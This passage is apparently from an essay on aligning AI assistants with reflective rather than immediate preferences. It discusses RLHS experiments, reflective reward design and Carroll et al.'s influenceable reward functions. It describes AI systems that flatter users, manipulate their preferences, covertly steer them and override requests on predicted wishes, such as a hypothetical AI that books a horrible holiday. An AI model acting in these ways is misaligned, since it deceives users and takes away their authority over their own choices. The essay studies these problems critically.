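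Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with each kind of feedback, using a language model in place of human raters. As training on immediate feedback continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while the real value of their purchases fell. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

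| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although the regret rate for one was nearly three times that for the other. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The experiment is also the clearest evidence here that a person's rating can fall once they know more, because the same people gave ratings before and after they learned more.

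The chatbot trained with hindsight also invented fewer facts than the original model on a separate set of tests. But its sycophancy score fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 70%. Training a chatbot not to lie about televisions may therefore do little to stop it from telling X that the sister is overreacting.

The later rating in this experiment is better informed, but it isn't necessarily a reflective preference. The researchers gave participants their requirement, and participants later learned only whether they had met it, so they had no chance to decide that they didn't need a new television. RLHS corrects the kind of mistake that X made with the supposedly free savings account, where everyone can agree on what went wrong.

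Hindsight might help more in cases of temptation. Someone looking back on an evening of short clips no longer feels the pull of the next one, and Allcott and colleagues' participants were looking back over the past three weeks when they expressed a wish to use their phones less. A rater who saw a simulated X eating a fifth takeaway in a row might pick the reply that helps X cook. But developers would have to decide how far ahead to simulate, because X might regret the flattering advice after a month without speaking to the sister and no longer regret it after five years.

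The simulation would also have to predict how the sister reacts, which is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K. If the simulation tended to show her forgiving X, the flattering reply would look better than it is.

### Talking it over before rating

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask people to reflect before the system models what they want. They start from the view that people often construct their preferences when a situation is unfamiliar, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student seemed to do with his two bets. Their system also builds a separate reward model for each person, so that minority views aren't lost in an average.

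A user first sees a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each one. A language model then guesses which features the user cares about and suggests others they might consider. The user says why these do or don't matter, and can go back and revise their earlier comments. Next, the system looks for an example that it finds hard to classify. If it gives an example a probability $p$ of being acceptable to the user and $1-p$ of being unacceptable, its uncertainty is

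$$U = 1 - |p - (1-p)|$$

An example with $p = 0.55$ has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with $p = 0.95$ has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system asks the user about the first. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on the user's behalf.

In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a small game where agents pick apples and collect rubbish in each other's orchards. The conversations took 16 minutes on average. Participants used 12 features between them, such as whether an agent stayed in its own orchard, and only two participants relied on exactly the same set. In the second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose in dilemmas where someone would be hurt. Afterwards, participants in both studies labelled 50 new cases.

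| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Simple neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The figures show how often each method matched the participants' own labels, adjusted in the first study because one label was more common than the other. With only four to six examples per person, reflection improved on comments alone by 9 and 12 percentage points, although the second gain is uncertain because that study was so small. But when people could supply 30 labels about the car, a simple neural network trained without their reasons did better than the conversation. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so a current model might get more out of the same conversations.

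This method comes closer than the others to capturing reflective preferences, because people had to consider their reasons and could change their minds. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study went back to revise their comments, as did one of the nine in the second. Several said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect involved. For example, someone who started with a rule about staying in one's own orchard might come to think that clearing up rubbish also mattered.

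Those suggestions also make the result harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test cases only after the conversation, so the system may have scored well partly because it had influenced the labels. The method without reflection was tested on the same labels but had no record of the suggestions. Blair and colleagues didn't compare the labels with ones collected before the conversation or several weeks later. The system could have been more accurate because it had learned people's views better, because it had moved them towards views it could predict, or both.

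Participants were also judging how an AI agent should behave towards others, so their answers were more about what is right than about what sort of people they wanted to be. A similar conversation with X could ask about X's wish directly. The system might suggest that X cares about keeping promises, and X might agree and ask for candid replies from then on. If the system had first suggested that X cares about not letting relatives push them around, X might have agreed with that instead. Researchers could test whether such answers are more than a response to the suggestion by giving similar people the two suggestions in different orders, then asking them again a month later without the system's help.

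## When an AI should act on a wish instead of an instruction

Suppose that on Sunday afternoon X tells an assistant, unprompted, "Help me stop working at night." At midnight on Tuesday, X is writing a funding application with the assistant and asks it to carry on with the next part. X has stated the wish, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it from ratings or past behaviour. But X has also given a clear instruction, and the assistant can't act on both.

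### Four ways to respond

The assistant could obey and draft the next part, which requires it to understand the request but nothing else about X. Obeying is best if the application is due at nine in the morning. But X wanted help with nights like this one, and an assistant that always obeys at midnight never gives that help. It may even make the problem worse, since X might have gone to bed rather than write the next part alone.

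The AI could remind X and then obey: "On Sunday you asked me to help you stop working at night. Shall I carry on, or save this for the morning?" To do this, it has to remember Sunday's request and recognise that a funding application counts as work. Reminders help people who have lost track of the time, but they do less for someone who remembers the request and wants to keep going anyway. X may also learn to dismiss them, much as people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment snoozed their time limits.

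A stricter assistant would hold X to the commitment and refuse to help until morning. It would need to know what X had agreed to and what the exceptions were. "Help me stop" might mean "remind me" or "help me finish earlier", whereas "don't work with me after eleven, even if I beg" is plainly a request to refuse. X may not have thought of any exceptions when making the commitment, and if the assistant guesses them wrong, X could miss the deadline. X could also work alone until three and lose more sleep than if the assistant had helped. Agreeing on terms in advance would prevent some of this. For example, X could cancel the rule at any time, but the change would take effect the next day, as changes to the phone limits did.

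Finally, the assistant could override X because it predicts that X would, on reflection, want to stop. This policy doesn't depend on Sunday's request, so the assistant could use it on people who never asked for help. The assistant would need to know how much the application matters to X, what kind of reflection counts, and whether that reflection would lead to a single answer. Its mistakes would also be hard to discover, because if it prevents X from working at midnight, X can't show that they would have been glad they worked.

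Some invented numbers show when refusing makes sense. Let $p$ be the probability that X would later wish they had stopped, $L$ the cost of working on in that case, and $D$ the cost of stopping when X had good reason to continue. Obeying has an expected cost of $pL$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$, so refusing is better only when

$$p > \frac{D}{L+D}$$

If a lost night's sleep counts as a harm of 2 and a missed deadline as a harm of 8, the assistant needs to be more than 80% sure that X would be glad to be stopped before it refuses. At $p = 0.6$, the expected harm is 1.2 from obeying and 3.2 from refusing. Suppose a reminder causes 0.1 in irritation, gets X to stop in half the cases where X would be glad of it, and never stops X otherwise. Its expected harm is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.7$, less than either. Reminding does well here because X knows about the deadline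 and the assistant may not. But if X comes to ignore reminders so often that they work in fewer than one in twelve of the cases where X would be glad to stop, they do more harm than they prevent.

When little depends on finishing tonight, refusing has a lower loss than the reminder. If $D$ is only 1, the loss is 0.4 for refusing and 0.7 for the reminder. This calculation leaves out X's objection to having software decide when they go to bed.

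### Whose decision it is

One argument for deferring to X at midnight is that the assistant may have misread X's wish. X may have made Sunday's request after one bad week, or meant it to cover email but not funding applications. This argument weakens as AI systems get better at understanding people.

The other argument is that people have authority over their own lives, which would be true even if the assistant never made mistakes. A friend who knows you will regret staying up can tell you so, but shouldn't hide your laptop. Interfering with someone's choices for their own good, without their consent, is *paternalism*, and correctly predicting their regret isn't the same as having their consent.

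The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly. The same concern applies to smaller matters such as bedtimes. A friend who hides a laptop interferes with one person, but a company's rule about late work would affect everyone who uses its product, including night-shift nurses and novelists with insomnia.

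The argument for acting on the wish is that the midnight request may be the lapse X wanted help with. On Sunday, X asked for help because they foresaw that they would want to carry on. The assistant can't give that help if a later instruction always cancels an earlier one. X's authority over their own life also includes making arrangements for their future self, as X does by putting money in an account they can't open for a year.

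So X's authority is a strong reason not to override X based on a prediction, but a much weaker reason not to refuse when X asked for the refusal. Sunday's request and Tuesday's are both X's own decisions. Bernheim and Rangel faced the same difficulty with choices made before and during temptation, and concluded that the choices alone couldn't resolve it.

X's reasons might help. If X says, "I'm on a roll", that is probably the feeling X wanted protection from. If X says, "They've moved the deadline to tomorrow morning", X has learned something since Sunday. The assistant can easily ask, and give more weight to Sunday's request when X has no new reason. X might invent a deadline, but an assistant that disbelieved X's account of their own work would cause worse problems than lost sleep.

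### A person with conflicting parts

In *The self-unalignment problem*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit (2023) argues that this sort of conflict is central to alignment, although most proposals leave it for later. They are designed to get an AI to do what a person wants, as if the person's wants were already consistent. In Kulveit's simple model, a person consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. One part of X wants to sleep and another wants to finish the application, and at midnight the process produces "carry on".

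If "what X wants" means whatever the process produces, the assistant should obey. Kulveit objects that this neglects the parts of X that lose. A capable AI might also work out how the parts interact and change the balance between them. In Kulveit's example, you ask an AI to help you be more productive at work, and it makes you care less about friends, family, sport and art because they compete for your attention. Similarly, an assistant could fulfil Sunday's request to get X to bed on time by making X stop caring about the work.

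Alternatively, the AI could serve the parts of a person's mind directly and work out a better compromise between them than the person has. In another of Kulveit's examples, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of their inner dialogue and concludes that they really want to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to start a fight. This is an extreme case of overriding a request because of a prediction. Even if the AI is right about the relationship, it hasn't given the person the help they asked for.

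Giving each part more time to think wouldn't necessarily be fair either, because some goals are easier to work out than others. Kulveit also discusses a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse, it must tend over time to favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Kulveit calls this "somewhat cruel". Suppose the part of X that wants to work is better at predicting how tired X will be tomorrow. That part would gradually get more say over X's evenings, although forecasting well doesn't make its wishes more important.

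X's meta-preferences may also conflict. X may wish to be someone who rests and someone who never lets colleagues down. Kulveit expects that a person's preferences and meta-preferences could settle into many stable combinations, perhaps infinitely many. He thinks CEV is aimed at the right problem but is far from anything a developer could turn into code. One reader suggested a more modest approach, in which an AI does what people say and avoids causing damage. That would rule out the horrible holiday, but it doesn't help much at midnight, because X has said two conflicting things.

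Even if an assistant found the right compromise, X might not accept it. Armstrong pointed out in 2019 that if an AI tells people what their true preferences are, they are likely to answer that no machine will tell them what they want, and to insist on something slightly different. If the assistant said, "You would really rather stop", X might keep working to prove it wrong, but might have gone to bed if told the opposite. With someone this contrary, the assistant's predictions can be correct only if it keeps them to itself.

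Armstrong suggested that if an AI's account of someone's preferences were safe enough, we might want the AI to steer the person subtly towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. That seems right, and secret steering would also take away the person's chance to correct the AI. An assistant can avoid some of the problem by repeating what X said on Sunday, without adding any claim about what X truly wants, though X may still be annoyed.

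### Approval that the assistant can change

Another way to choose between the policies is to ask X later which one they approve of, but the assistant partly shapes that approval. An assistant scored on X's satisfaction could learn to tell X that successful people sleep very little. X would then stop worrying about late nights and rate them highly. Hindsight worked in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment because the chatbot couldn't change the televisions, but here the assistant can change how X judges the late nights.

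*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts from a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health, since that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet and the assistant, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

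Standard methods give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. At each step $t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$. The action can affect both the next situation and the next cognitive state. The same event can therefore receive different scores from different versions of the person, and a developer has to decide which scores to add up. Two of the options are

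$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The real-time sum scores each step by how the person sees it at that point, while the initial sum scores every step by how they would have seen it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob scores each step with conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. Over ten such steps, the real-time sum is $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$, because Bob objects only once. The original Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000 in total. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best according to every version of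 Bob.

Relying on the original Bob's preferences can go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the initial sum rewards the AI for keeping him one. If he came to his senses by chance, the AI would convert him again. The scores also don't determine whether an influence is bad. A child who hates piano lessons and later loves them could have the same scores as Bob, yet many people would approve of the lessons.

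Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
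| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Privileged | One version that the developer considers correct, as in CEV | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

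The real-time objective might reward the assistant for talking X out of any concern about sleep. The initial objective might make the assistant refuse to work at midnight long after X had taken a night job and changed their mind for good reason. Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help. The AI benefits from converting Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a short horizon protects him. But a short horizon also encourages clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them trust the recommendations less later.

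The last objective in the table is the cautious rule that *Constructive Alignment* set aside. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. At midnight, even doing nothing takes a side. An assistant that does nothing doesn't draft the next part, so it gives Sunday's X what they wanted and frustrates Tuesday's X. Drafting the next part fails the test because Sunday's X objects, and even a reminder could fail if some version of X would find it more irritating than silence.

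Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. They suspect that when preferences change, no single definition of the best policy is correct. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which past or future self to serve. That is a good reason to look for policies that the different versions of X could all tolerate. A reminder probably comes closest, because it takes a few seconds of X's time at midnight and gives X some of the help they asked for on Sunday.

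### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

Both companies have published rules that bear on X's request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, had come to doubt that an idealised self can settle what a person should value.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider what users want now, their deeper goals, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. They write that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. X's request on Sunday is similar because it gives Claude reason to think X might not endorse its help at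 midnight.

Other passages favour doing what X asks. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and against lecturing, moralising and unnecessary checking. The most natural reading is that Claude should mention Sunday's request once and then help. If it did refuse, it would have to say so, rather than quietly write a poor draft in the hope that X would give up and go to bed.

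OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. This allows exceptions but doesn't settle which of X's two instructions is the clearer signal. Tuesday's is more recent and more specific, but Sunday's was about exactly this situation.

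*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the changes, quotes a passage closer to X's case. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. On reflection, a user might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments better. The model can raise such points, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

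This clearly rules out overriding X on the basis of a prediction, and it supports reminding X and then obeying. It is less clear about holding X to a commitment, because Sunday's request is a decision X has already made. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Spec's section on context explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. But Mowshowitz summarises the section as saying that a user's history should not override the details of the current request. That favours Tuesday's request, unless Sunday's was itself an instruction about how to handle Tuesday's.

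On an ordinary midnight, then, Claude and OpenAI's models should probably act alike, but the companies describe reflection differently. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to judge whether a person would endorse relying on it, so Claude has to form a view of what X would prefer on reflection. OpenAI treats reflection as something the user does with the model's help, and leaves the conclusion to the user. The difference would matter most if X had never mentioned working at night. Claude might infer from weeks of exhausted messages that relying on it this much wasn't in X's interest, and encourage X to rest. OpenAI's wording would let a model raise the same concern, but puts more emphasis on X reaching the conclusion.

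A harder test would be a user who had said on Sunday, "Refuse me after eleven, whatever I say." The bug-fixing example and the angry email don't settle this case, because neither user asked in advance for a refusal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. An example with this stricter request would make OpenAI choose between the user's instructions on Sunday and on Tuesday.
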